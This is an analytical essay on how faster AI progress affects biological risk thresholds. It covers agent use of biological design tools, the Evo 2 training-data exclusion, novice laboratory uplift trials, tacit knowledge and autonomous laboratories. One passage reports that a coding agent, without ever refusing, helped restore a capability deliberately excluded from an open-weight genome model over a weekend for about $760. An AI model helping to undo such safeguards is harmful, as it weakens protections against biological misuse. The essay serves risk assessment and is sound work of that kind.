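Biology also benefits from AI's progress in software. A biological design tool is a specialised AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Many of these tools are hard for inexperienced people to use because they come as collections of code with particular data formats and obscure settings. A coding agent can handle the code, formats and settings.

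*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested how well seven models choose biological tools. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three that anyone can download. Each of the 61 questions was asked both as multiple choice and as an open question. When the questions only described what a tool should do, many models scored around 80%. When they described a particular biological goal, scores fell to roughly 30–70%. The goals were often risky, so some models refused to answer, but scores also fell among models that answered nearly everything. The two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been harder.

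The agents then had to operate two tools, one that predicts the effects of mutations in viral proteins and one that designs proteins. Many often succeeded, and their failures usually came from a single slip, such as overlooking missing data and submitting a protein of the wrong length. Grok 4.3 often gave up on the design task because it wrongly assumed the computer was too weak to run the tool. Lee and colleagues think even a user who didn't know the tools could have corrected many such mistakes.

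Adding more biological information to some versions of the tasks did not reliably help the agents. Careless handling of files and data seems to have held them back more than ignorance of biology. Better coding agents should make fewer of these mistakes, so research aimed entirely at software could also improve biological ability.

The study covers only the beginning of a design project. The researchers installed the tools in advance, and they did not ask the agents to sort good designs from bad ones or test any designs in a laboratory. They also had no human scores for comparison, so the results can't show how much an agent would help a novice or an expert. Some of the strongest models refused most of the work on viral proteins, so their ability is largely unmeasured.

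In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents could help people modify biological tools and build new ones, as well as operate existing ones. Building a biological tool is a machine-learning project, usually much smaller than building a leading language model. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to make Boltz-1, an open-source model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. If automation sped up machine-learning research in general, it would speed up projects like theirs too.

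### Measurements that nobody has made

A faster team still needs training data for the tool. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of measured protein structures that took scientists decades to build and cost about $12 billion, roughly 12,000 times the 2021 training cost. In a field without such a collection, cheaper training barely changes the total cost of repeating that success.

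Many fields have far too many possible designs to measure them all. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 variants that differ from it in one place, because each position could hold any of 19 other amino acids, and nearly 1.8 million that differ in two. Laboratories can test many variants at once, but only a tiny part of the full range, so a tool has to predict the rest from existing measurements. Predicting how a whole organism would behave inside a host is much harder than predicting whether one protein keeps its shape.

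Researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and laboratory tests found 16 that were viable. But in a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues noted that no published study had taken an AI-designed human pathogen from design to experimental confirmation. They also warned against treating a new sequence as dangerous, because designing a protein, a genome and a viable organism are separate achievements.

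Other useful data isn't public, because companies keep valuable results to themselves and researchers sometimes withhold dangerous ones. Faster AI research can't use data it has no access to, but it might reduce the shortage by producing models that learn more from the same measurements or collect results scattered through the appendices of published papers. Drug companies and governments are also paying for large new datasets, which robots might eventually produce faster.

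Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they are uncertain, and they expect its strength to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict. So biological design probably has no single value of *s*. It could be close to 1 where existing data is enough and close to 0 where progress depends on experiments that nobody has done.

### Leaving data out on purpose

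Developers can also create a shortage deliberately by removing dangerous material from a model's training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants so that the model could still help with most of biology but would be of little use for designing a human virus.

The exclusion worked at first. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next letter in a sequence, and pure guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4. On a set of viruses that infect humans, Evo 2's median perplexity was about 3.6, which isn't much better than guessing.

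But Evo 2 is open-weight, so others can continue training it on the missing data. At least two research teams had already recovered part of the excluded ability this way. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, then tried to repeat one team's result using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attempt took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

Median perplexity fell to 2.44 on the viruses in the new training data. On viruses the model had not seen, it fell only from 3.60 to 3.09, which could have been chance (*p* = 0.10). Lukosiute stopped the training early, so the experiment doesn't show how much ability someone could eventually recover. Righetti and colleagues consider the danger from this model low because other public models already do better at some of the relevant tasks.

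The biologist who had done the same work earlier needed several weeks. This comparison may overstate the agent's ability, because Lukosiute could use training code that other researchers had since published, and she already knew how to train AI models. The earlier team had withheld its dataset, but the agent assembled a similar one from public sources. It is still reasonable to conclude that when a model is open-weight and the missing data is public, excluding that data from training mostly delays people from restoring the capability, and that better coding agents shorten the delay. The delay should be longer if the underlying measurements are restricted too, which is why Righetti and colleagues want tighter control over the most dangerous new datasets.

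A company that keeps its model's weights private is in a stronger position, since outsiders can't retrain the model without stealing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness in cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. If that is right, a developer can hold back one dangerous ability while the model improves at nearly everything else. But the Evo 2 results may not carry over to language models, because the same biological facts appear in many kinds of training text and are harder to remove. A model with web access can also look up some of what it never learned.

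### Which thresholds could digital progress reach?

Digital progress could bring a model to the thresholds for helping novices, at least as companies apply them. These thresholds include OpenAI's High level, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google's CBRN level. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview passed CB-1, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway because the model gave specific information that could save even experts a lot of time. That evidence did not require a novice to complete any laboratory work. So *s* may be close to 1 for the date when safeguards become necessary, but it is probably lower for the date when many novices could make a weapon.

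Digital progress could also provide much of what is needed to reach CB-2, because the team supplies the laboratory and the practical skill. Better general reasoning might provide the scientific judgement that Mythos Preview lacked, but part of a specialist's judgement about a novel agent comes from seeing how experiments turn out. Suppose CB-2 were 24 months away and 6 of those months were spent waiting for experimental results. If the digital work went three times as fast, reaching CB-2 would take 12 months, compared with 8 if all the work were digital.

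Only one of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level for biology, expert uplift, could come largely from digital progress, because the experts already know how to work in a laboratory.

Anthropic's current wording of CB-2 may also miss one digital route. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the revised threshold covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and raises the concern that this leaves out other methods. For example, a coding agent might help a team build a much better design tool without showing a leading virologist's judgement. Righetti and colleagues found no sign that AI companies systematically test for this, although many already test the coding skills it would require.

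## How much does laboratory work hold biological capability back?

A novice who gets advice from a model still has to carry it out in the laboratory, and faster AI research doesn't make cells grow faster. But laboratory work can cause delay in three places, and only one of them slows the model itself.

Laboratory work slows the training of a model when an experiment is the only way to score what the model has done, and this holds back the model's own ability. It also slows testing, because researchers need months to find out what people can do with a model's help, but this only delays when they learn of the model's ability. Finally, it limits what somebody can do with that ability, because turning the model's advice into a result takes slow, hands-on work with whatever equipment and materials the person can get.

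### Teaching and testing

Even a highly automated laboratory gives a model few chances to learn from its mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots ran them. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing proteins, but in only six rounds over six months. GPT-5 therefore received new results about once a month, and a developer who wanted to train a model on them would have had to wait just as long.

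Developers can avoid some of this waiting by using past experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turns the records of real laboratories into 20 tasks. An AI agent sees the evidence the scientists had at the time and chooses the next step. The benchmark then compares the agent's choice with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other models met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so their main weakness was judging what mattered.

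Each agent tried each task only once, and a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one. Still, a developer with a large archive of such decisions could probably train this kind of judgement much faster than anyone could run the experiments.

Trials with people are harder to speed up, because researchers have to recruit participants, provide a laboratory and wait while beginners learn. The largest trial so far began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. If AI progress became three times as fast, a trial and publication process lasting those same eight months would span two years of progress at the present pace. The results would describe models that hardly anyone still used, and companies would have to rely even more on written tests.

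### The largest laboratory trial

By early 2025, models were outscoring virologists on written questions, but it was unclear how much that would help novices in a laboratory, as one of the trial's researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026).

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

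Participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and judge whether they were succeeding. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

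Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. A difference of one person is not evidence that the models made people worse at the tasks.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues broke four tasks into a total of 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

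Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to well over a doubling. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit, but they chose it after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

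The trial was also too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. At the completion rate they observed, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. However, an effect as large as the roughly fourfold gain in odds that Zhang and colleagues found on written questions looks unlikely, at least for those models and users.

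Participants used the best models available in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, but they had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. They couldn't study at home, and eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory skills. On the other hand, they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore provides evidence about one part of the physical work and very little about the rest.

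### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The participants' notebooks and conversations with the models suggest that the novices did not fully know what to do. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked closely at one of the core tasks, which began with a choice of materials and method that a person could make entirely at a computer.

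Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right materials. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded.

So 31 people went wrong at the computer, where the models often gave bad advice, and 17 failed later. Success at the hands-on part was as high as 41%, instead of the 21% the original count implied. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, with no improvement in anyone's practical skill. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been worse at the practical work.

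Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Better models can correct such errors without any change in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. If they are right, the accelerated share *s* for a novice's success is higher than the trial's headline result suggests, though still well below 1.

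### Other laboratory evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the other published trial, which had only ten participants. All were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Their task was a routine three-day procedure with harmless material.

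Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the others. If the model had made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still have been in the group with the model about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the comparison group, although its account of the attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone.

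AISI's results suggest that models help novices more than the larger trial found, but it has published few details. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that novices in AISI's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model. This is difficult to compare with the larger trial without knowing how many novices succeeded, or how many would have succeeded using only the internet.

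AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives figures for work outside the laboratory. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure as people with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI tested some AI-generated procedures in a real laboratory to check its scoring.

There seems to be no published laboratory trial with models from 2026, or with experienced biologists using any model. This is a serious gap because CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level are about trained people. Chan and colleagues point out that the benefit may depend on what users already know, and that experts could use AI to work in a neighbouring field. Experts are also more likely to recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. The fact that novices gained little from 2025 models is therefore weak evidence about what a professional team could gain.

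Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. These researchers already have the practical skills, which suggests that teaching a novice those skills would not remove all of the delay that laboratory work causes.

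### Can a model supply practical skill?

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A baker can feel when dough needs more flour, but a beginner won't get that feel from reading her recipe. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, because people learn all three by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision.

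The term covers several abilities, and a model could supply some of them more easily than others. Written advice may be enough to pass on a trick that the official instructions leave out but somebody once described in a forum. Judging whether cells look healthy depends on sight, so a model that can interpret photographs might help. A steady hand comes only with practice, although a good coach can point out the learner's mistakes.

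In the large 2025 trial, 60% of participants with access to models uploaded images to them, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task. Both this group and the group without models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do the work apparently taught participants things that text did not, and they could do that without AI.

Growing cells was also easier than the researchers had expected. More than half of the people with only the internet managed it, although the researchers had thought beginners would need a mentor to learn to keep cells free of contamination and to recognise healthy ones. For this skill at least, tacit knowledge was a lower barrier than specialists believed, with or without a language model.

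Live coaching was disappointing too. Before their main experiment, Romero-Severson and colleagues had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. Most found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

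These are failings of particular models, and newer ones may not share them. AISI found that by 2025 models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments, so models may already have much of the knowledge a coach needs. A coach also needs to see what is happening at the bench, which is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI built it because images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. A model that does well on it could probably give better advice about a disappointing result, though it might still teach hand movements poorly.

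Specialists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience to stop people. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that models provide knowledge but not muscle memory, and that most of the difficult steps are physical.

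The two sides disagree partly because they have different projects in mind. Where basic skills are enough, a patient person can learn them from videos and repetition, so the need for tacit knowledge mostly slows that person down. To develop a novel agent, even an expert team would have to test its designs repeatedly in the real world, and an analysis from the University of Cambridge calls the move to the physical world a "significant pinch point". Better coaching would do little to shorten that testing.

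### A chain of uncertain steps

Olvera also argues that a long series of difficult steps protects against misuse, even if AI makes some of them easier. Suppose a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and fails if any one of them fails. The chance of completing it is

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

If a model raises three of the steps to 90% and does nothing for the other four, the chance becomes

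0.9^3 × 0.5^4 ≈ 4.6%

That is almost six times as high, but the project still fails more than 95% of the time because only a few steps have improved and several others remain unreliable.

The calculation allows only one try at each step, though, and people who fail usually try again. With three independent tries, the chance of getting through a 50% step is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. The chance of getting through all seven is then

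0.875^7 ≈ 39%

Allowing retries therefore makes far more difference here than the model does:

| | One try at each step | Up to three tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| All seven steps at 50% | 0.8% | 39% |
| Three steps raised to 90% | 4.6% | 58% |

The 39% is no more reliable than the 0.8%, because it assumes that each try is independent. A person who has misunderstood a step will probably make the same mistake all three times. In the extreme case, if repeating a step never changed the result, the chance would stay at 0.8% however often she tried. Participants in the large trial had unlimited attempts, yet few finished. Some ran out of time, but others had chosen the wrong materials, so repeating the work carefully wouldn't have helped them.

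Success may also be correlated across steps, since some people are much better at laboratory work than others. If half of all people would pass every step and the other half would fail every step, each step would have a 50% success rate, but half the people would complete the project. Multiplying average success rates can therefore badly underestimate how likely the most capable people are to succeed, and they are the ones to worry about.

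A person's chance of success also depends on how soon she learns that a step has failed. If she finds out only at the end that one of the seven steps failed, three tries means doing the whole project three times. Her chance of succeeding at least once is then about 2.3%, compared with 39% for someone who can check and retry each step as she goes. A model that was good at diagnosing failures could close much of this gap without improving her manual skill.

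A small improvement at every step can matter more than a large one at a few. If models made each of the seven steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, as Hong and colleagues estimate, the chance of completing them all with one try at each would rise from 0.8% to about 9%. At the low end of their interval, 0.74, it would fall to about 0.1%. Their estimate comes from tasks with unlimited attempts, so it doesn't apply directly to single tries, but the calculation shows how much a modest and uncertain effect could compound over a long project.

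When someone can retry failed steps, the difficulty of lab work affects how long she takes more than whether she succeeds. Suppose each try takes two weeks, failures are independent, and she can repeat every step until it works. She will need 14 tries on average across all the steps, or 28 weeks. If a model raises the success rate of three steps to 90%, she will need about 11 tries, or just under 23 weeks. The model saves her about a fifth of the time, but she would have finished without it.

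Someone who has little money or fears discovery can't keep trying indefinitely, so a model's help might decide whether their project succeeds. But even with perfect advice and no failed tries, seven steps of two weeks each would take at least 14 weeks, unless the steps became faster or some of them could run at the same time.

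## Could faster AI remove the limits set by laboratories and data?

AI might shorten the laboratory steps too. A better model could choose experiments well enough that a project needs ten rounds instead of twenty, replace some of those rounds with simulations, and have robots run the rest overnight. The part of the work that the delay formula treats as fixed would then shrink, and biology would lag behind cyber only temporarily. This is probably the most serious objection to expecting a lasting gap between fields, and the disagreement is mostly about how long the lag would last.

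### Two views of the same limits

Dario Amodei made the best-known case that biology would speed up enormously. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks what the marginal returns to intelligence would be, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and Amodei lists five things that could limit intelligence in a similar way:

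- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict some chaotic systems far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, ethics and habits rule out some shortcuts.
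- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. AI might find ways to use cells in a dish to learn what researchers now learn from live animals, or help build instruments to collect the missing data. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

He bases this on how biology has advanced so far. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, and often somebody could have made them much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for scientific reasoning, similarly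 told Scientific American, in *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments.

The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks because it was chosen after the idea had worked. Clever people also had ideas that failed because they lacked a necessary measurement, and those ideas don't appear on lists of great discoveries.

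Even Amodei expects biology to go about 10 times as fast, not 100 times. Researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times to learn things they can't work out by logic, and each repetition takes time. By his estimate, then, biology would speed up less than work that AI can do entirely at a computer.

Some readers think *Machines of Loving Grace* is too cautious. In an online discussion of the essay, one asked how anybody could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around these bottlenecks. Another commenter thought human-like robots could make real-world experiments at least ten times as fast as when AI has to work through people.

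The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept many of the same limits but draw a very different conclusion. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their 2025 paper, distinguishes inventing a capability from building products with it and from the spread of those products. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it. Because a long chain of causes lies between the two, they worry less about the speed of development. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI.

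Their argument is mainly about effects on society, and a model can cross a company's capability threshold before anyone has built a product with it. The argument is therefore better evidence that harm would lag behind capability than that one threshold would lag behind another. It does apply to the physical route to OpenAI's Critical level for biology, since a model can't complete laboratory work until somebody has built and installed the equipment. But one reason new technology spreads slowly is that millions of people and institutions have to change how they work, and a single well-equipped team doesn't have to wait for them.

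In a later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but points out that this doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. That is fair, although it doesn't show when AI would stop doing so. Automated laboratories provide some early evidence.

### What people still did at Ginkgo

GPT-5's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic laboratories, aimed to make a protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost fell 40%, from $698 per gram, the best published result, to $422. They say they tested 29,527 different mixtures. The more widely reported figure of 36,000 probably counts some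 mixtures more than once. The paper had not been peer reviewed when NPR covered it in 2026, according to WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*.

GPT-5 designed the mixtures, interpreted the results and wrote notebook entries about what to try next. People prepared the liquids and loaded them into the machines. When repeated measurements varied too much, they changed several of the solutions and tested them by hand. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that staff filled themselves. In the robots' plates, the same mixture made less than a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because it got less oxygen.

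Halfway through, the staff improved the cell extract and the DNA template, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper whose record it was trying to beat. Results improved sharply in the next round, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to the model. GPT-5 deserves some credit, because it had suggested several of the ingredients that were important in that paper before seeing it. It also once requested a negative amount of water, which the technicians had to work around.

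The timing is more revealing than the saving. Each mixture needed 20 hours to react, and Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse the results and design new experiments. Six rounds of 21 hours come to 126 hours, or a little over five days, but the project took six months. Most of the other time went on things that people or robots could in principle do faster, such as filling 480 plates, waiting for busy machines, buying ingredients and fixing the process. Only about 3% of the six months was unavoidable waiting. (Scientific American says the project took two months, which would make it about 9%.)

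This was an unusually favourable case, though. The team chose a protein that glows green, so the robots could measure success quickly and clearly, and nothing had to grow during the experiments. A project with living cells would have involved much more waiting, which robots could not have removed.

### A week to store one sentence

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, did more of the work without people. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that search the literature, plan a procedure, check which materials are in stock, write code for the machines and check the results. In the main demonstration, the agents stored a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. This took 162.9 hours and 9,365 machine steps on 25 instruments, and people only had to refill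 the materials.

*Nature* published the work on November 4, 2026. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that the demonstration involved 11,382 machine operations and recovered the data without errors. People still restocked supplies and maintained the machines. Storing one sentence took almost a week, so the demonstration is better evidence that AI can coordinate a long procedure than that it can make one fast.

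AutoDNA saved time by scheduling better. In one test, three users asked for different experiments at once, and one experiment needed a heater that was already in use. The agents rewrote that procedure for another machine that could also hold a steady temperature. All three experiments finished in 304 minutes, compared with 473 if they had waited in a queue. In another test, running similar procedures side by side cut the time from 1,435 minutes to 399. Both savings came from better software on the same machines, which is the kind of improvement that faster AI research should produce.

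The agents also caught an error in their own code that would have made the machines heat and measure empty containers. Such checks matter because a procedure can read well and still fail when a machine runs it. Jiang et al. (2026), who built a similar system called ProtoPilot, point out that the scientist's intention, the quantities and the limits of each device must stay consistent from the written plan to the physical experiment.

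### How far robots are from running a laboratory

Mistakes that nobody notices are harder to deal with. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination, mixed-up samples and gradual drift as persistent problems in biology. The laboratory loses a night if a robot fails and stops, but if the robot carries on, the AI plans the next round of experiments from false results. A faster laboratory would then collect more false results.

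The A-Lab in Berkeley, a materials lab rather than a biology lab, has had both physical breakdowns and disputed results. It works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American, but a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop it until a graduate student answers the alert. In 2023 its team reported making dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new, and the team later had to correct the paper.

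Laboratories like these are still rare. In late 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, drew on 21 experts for a survey of AI in biology. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* reports that laboratory robots were not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually needed a person's physical help. Cost is one reason. R&D World, a trade publication, calls total automation expensive and complex.

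But researchers may not need to own the robots. In March 2026 Ginkgo began selling remote experiments in its laboratory from $39 each. One building can serve many customers this way, so counting automated laboratories underestimates how many people could use one. Teran warns that automation also removes the trained staff who might notice and question dangerous work, so operators would have to build in other checks.

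### Delays that shrink and delays that don't

Delays caused by labour are probably the easiest to reduce. A laboratory that runs continuously has 168 working hours a week instead of 40, or 4.2 times as many, even if its robots move no faster than people. Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *Self-driving cars are hitting the streets*, writes that an automated laboratory could do a person's weekly work in under two days. Better scheduling also shortens queues, and better planning reduces failed attempts.

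Running a laboratory day and night doesn't make cells grow faster, because they already grow overnight. Growing a hundred cultures at once saves time when the experiments are independent, but much less when each one depends on the result of the last.

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with 5 days of growth and 15 days of labour and queues, for a total of 200 days. If robots cut the 15 days to 1, the project takes 60 days. If better planning also halves the number of rounds, it takes 30, which is almost seven times as fast. But 25 of those 30 days are growth, so making the robots ten times faster again would save only four and a half days. Even dramatic early gains from automation could therefore be a poor guide to later gains.

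AI might not be able to halve the number of rounds yet, given how rarely the agents in LabBench picked the right next experiment.

Construction and supply also take time. The US Department of Energy is paying for a laboratory with 97 robots in Washington State, which Ginkgo doesn't expect to be running until 2030. In the protein project, GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might have lowered the cost, but the team left most of them out because no company sold them. AI could help design a building or a new enzyme, but people or machines would still have to make it.

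Permission is different because people can choose to give it faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. A more capable model could give regulators better evidence, but they would still have to make the decision.

### Can simulation replace measurement?

Simulation could avoid the slowest work, because simulated cells grow as fast as the computer allows. Researchers can build a simulation from the laws of physics or train a model on past measurements to predict new ones. Teran thinks physics-based models may go beyond existing data for single molecules, for example by designing enzymes with new functions. A whole cell has far too many interacting parts to calculate its behaviour from physics, so researchers mostly train "virtual cells" on measurements of how real cells respond when disturbed.

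This creates a circular problem where measurements are scarce, because the simulation needs the data it is supposed to replace. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible designs for an industrial enzyme would work. A simulation trained on similar enzymes might keep 9 of those 10 and reject 90% of the others, leaving 108 to test. In an unfamiliar area, the same simulation might be no better than chance and keep a tenth of both the working and the non-working designs. The researchers would then test 100 designs and find one that works, the same success rate as without the simulation. They also wouldn't know which situation they were in until they had tested some designs.

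Where data is missing, simulation can reduce the number of measurements needed but can't replace the first ones. AI can help by choosing the measurements that would improve the simulation most, and Teran expects models to do this routinely within two to five years. Each improvement still takes another round of laboratory work. R&D World describes a proposed system whose "digital twin", a simulated copy of the real thing, becomes more accurate with each experimental cycle.

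The experts Teran interviewed disagreed about how much data is missing. Some thought biologists already "have all the data points we need" and lacked only something clever enough to connect them. Others thought the existing data was too messy and incomplete for big advances. AlphaFold's success fits both views. Its training data had been public for years before anyone built a model that could use it so well, but the model could not have worked without that data. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, stresses the importance of data. He told Scientific American he worries that researchers will train AI on whatever data exists because improving the data costs more.

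If the optimists are right, better algorithms could produce a lot of progress at once, and the gap between biology and cyber could close suddenly. If not, it would close only as fast as laboratories produced good measurements. Current evidence doesn't rule out either possibility, and the answer may well differ between parts of biology.

### How long could a gap last?

The date when robots become widely available matters as much as how good they are. Take again the two invented thresholds 24 months away, with accelerated shares of 0.95 and 0.4, at fivefold acceleration. The slower threshold has 14.4 months of laboratory work, of which 10 months are labour, queues and failed attempts. Robots could do that part four times as fast, but they can't shorten the other 4.4 months. If laboratory work follows the digital work and the mix of delays stays the same throughout, the thresholds arrive as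 follows:

| | Faster threshold, months | Slower threshold, months | Gap, to the nearest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 5.8 | 16.3 | 11 |
| Robots available now | 5.8 | 8.8 | 3 |
| Robots available after 12 months | 5.8 | 14.1 | 8 |

In this example, robots that arrive a year late save only about two months, because people have already done most of the laboratory work. Rapid AI progress makes robots more likely to arrive too late to save much time, since it brings the faster threshold closer while the new laboratories are still being built. A gap between the thresholds can therefore be temporary but still last throughout the period when a company must decide what to prepare for first.

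Forecasts suggest that this period could be several years. In March 2026, Teran predicted that automated laboratories would become much better within 6 to 18 months, moving towards rooms that need no people. Teran also predicted that AI would run laboratory work at least as well as experts within two to five years. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares his laboratory to Waymo's driverless cars five years ago, but he sells laboratory robots and may be optimistic. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects humanoid robots with skilful hands to take over tasks such as handling mice in the coming years, but gives no date.

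Most of the gap caused by labour and queues could plausibly disappear around 2030 for routine work with molecules. It would probably last longer for work with living tissue or animals, and longest where nobody has made the basic measurements. Even if Amodei is right about a tenfold speedup, a study that now needs ten years to produce results would still take a year.

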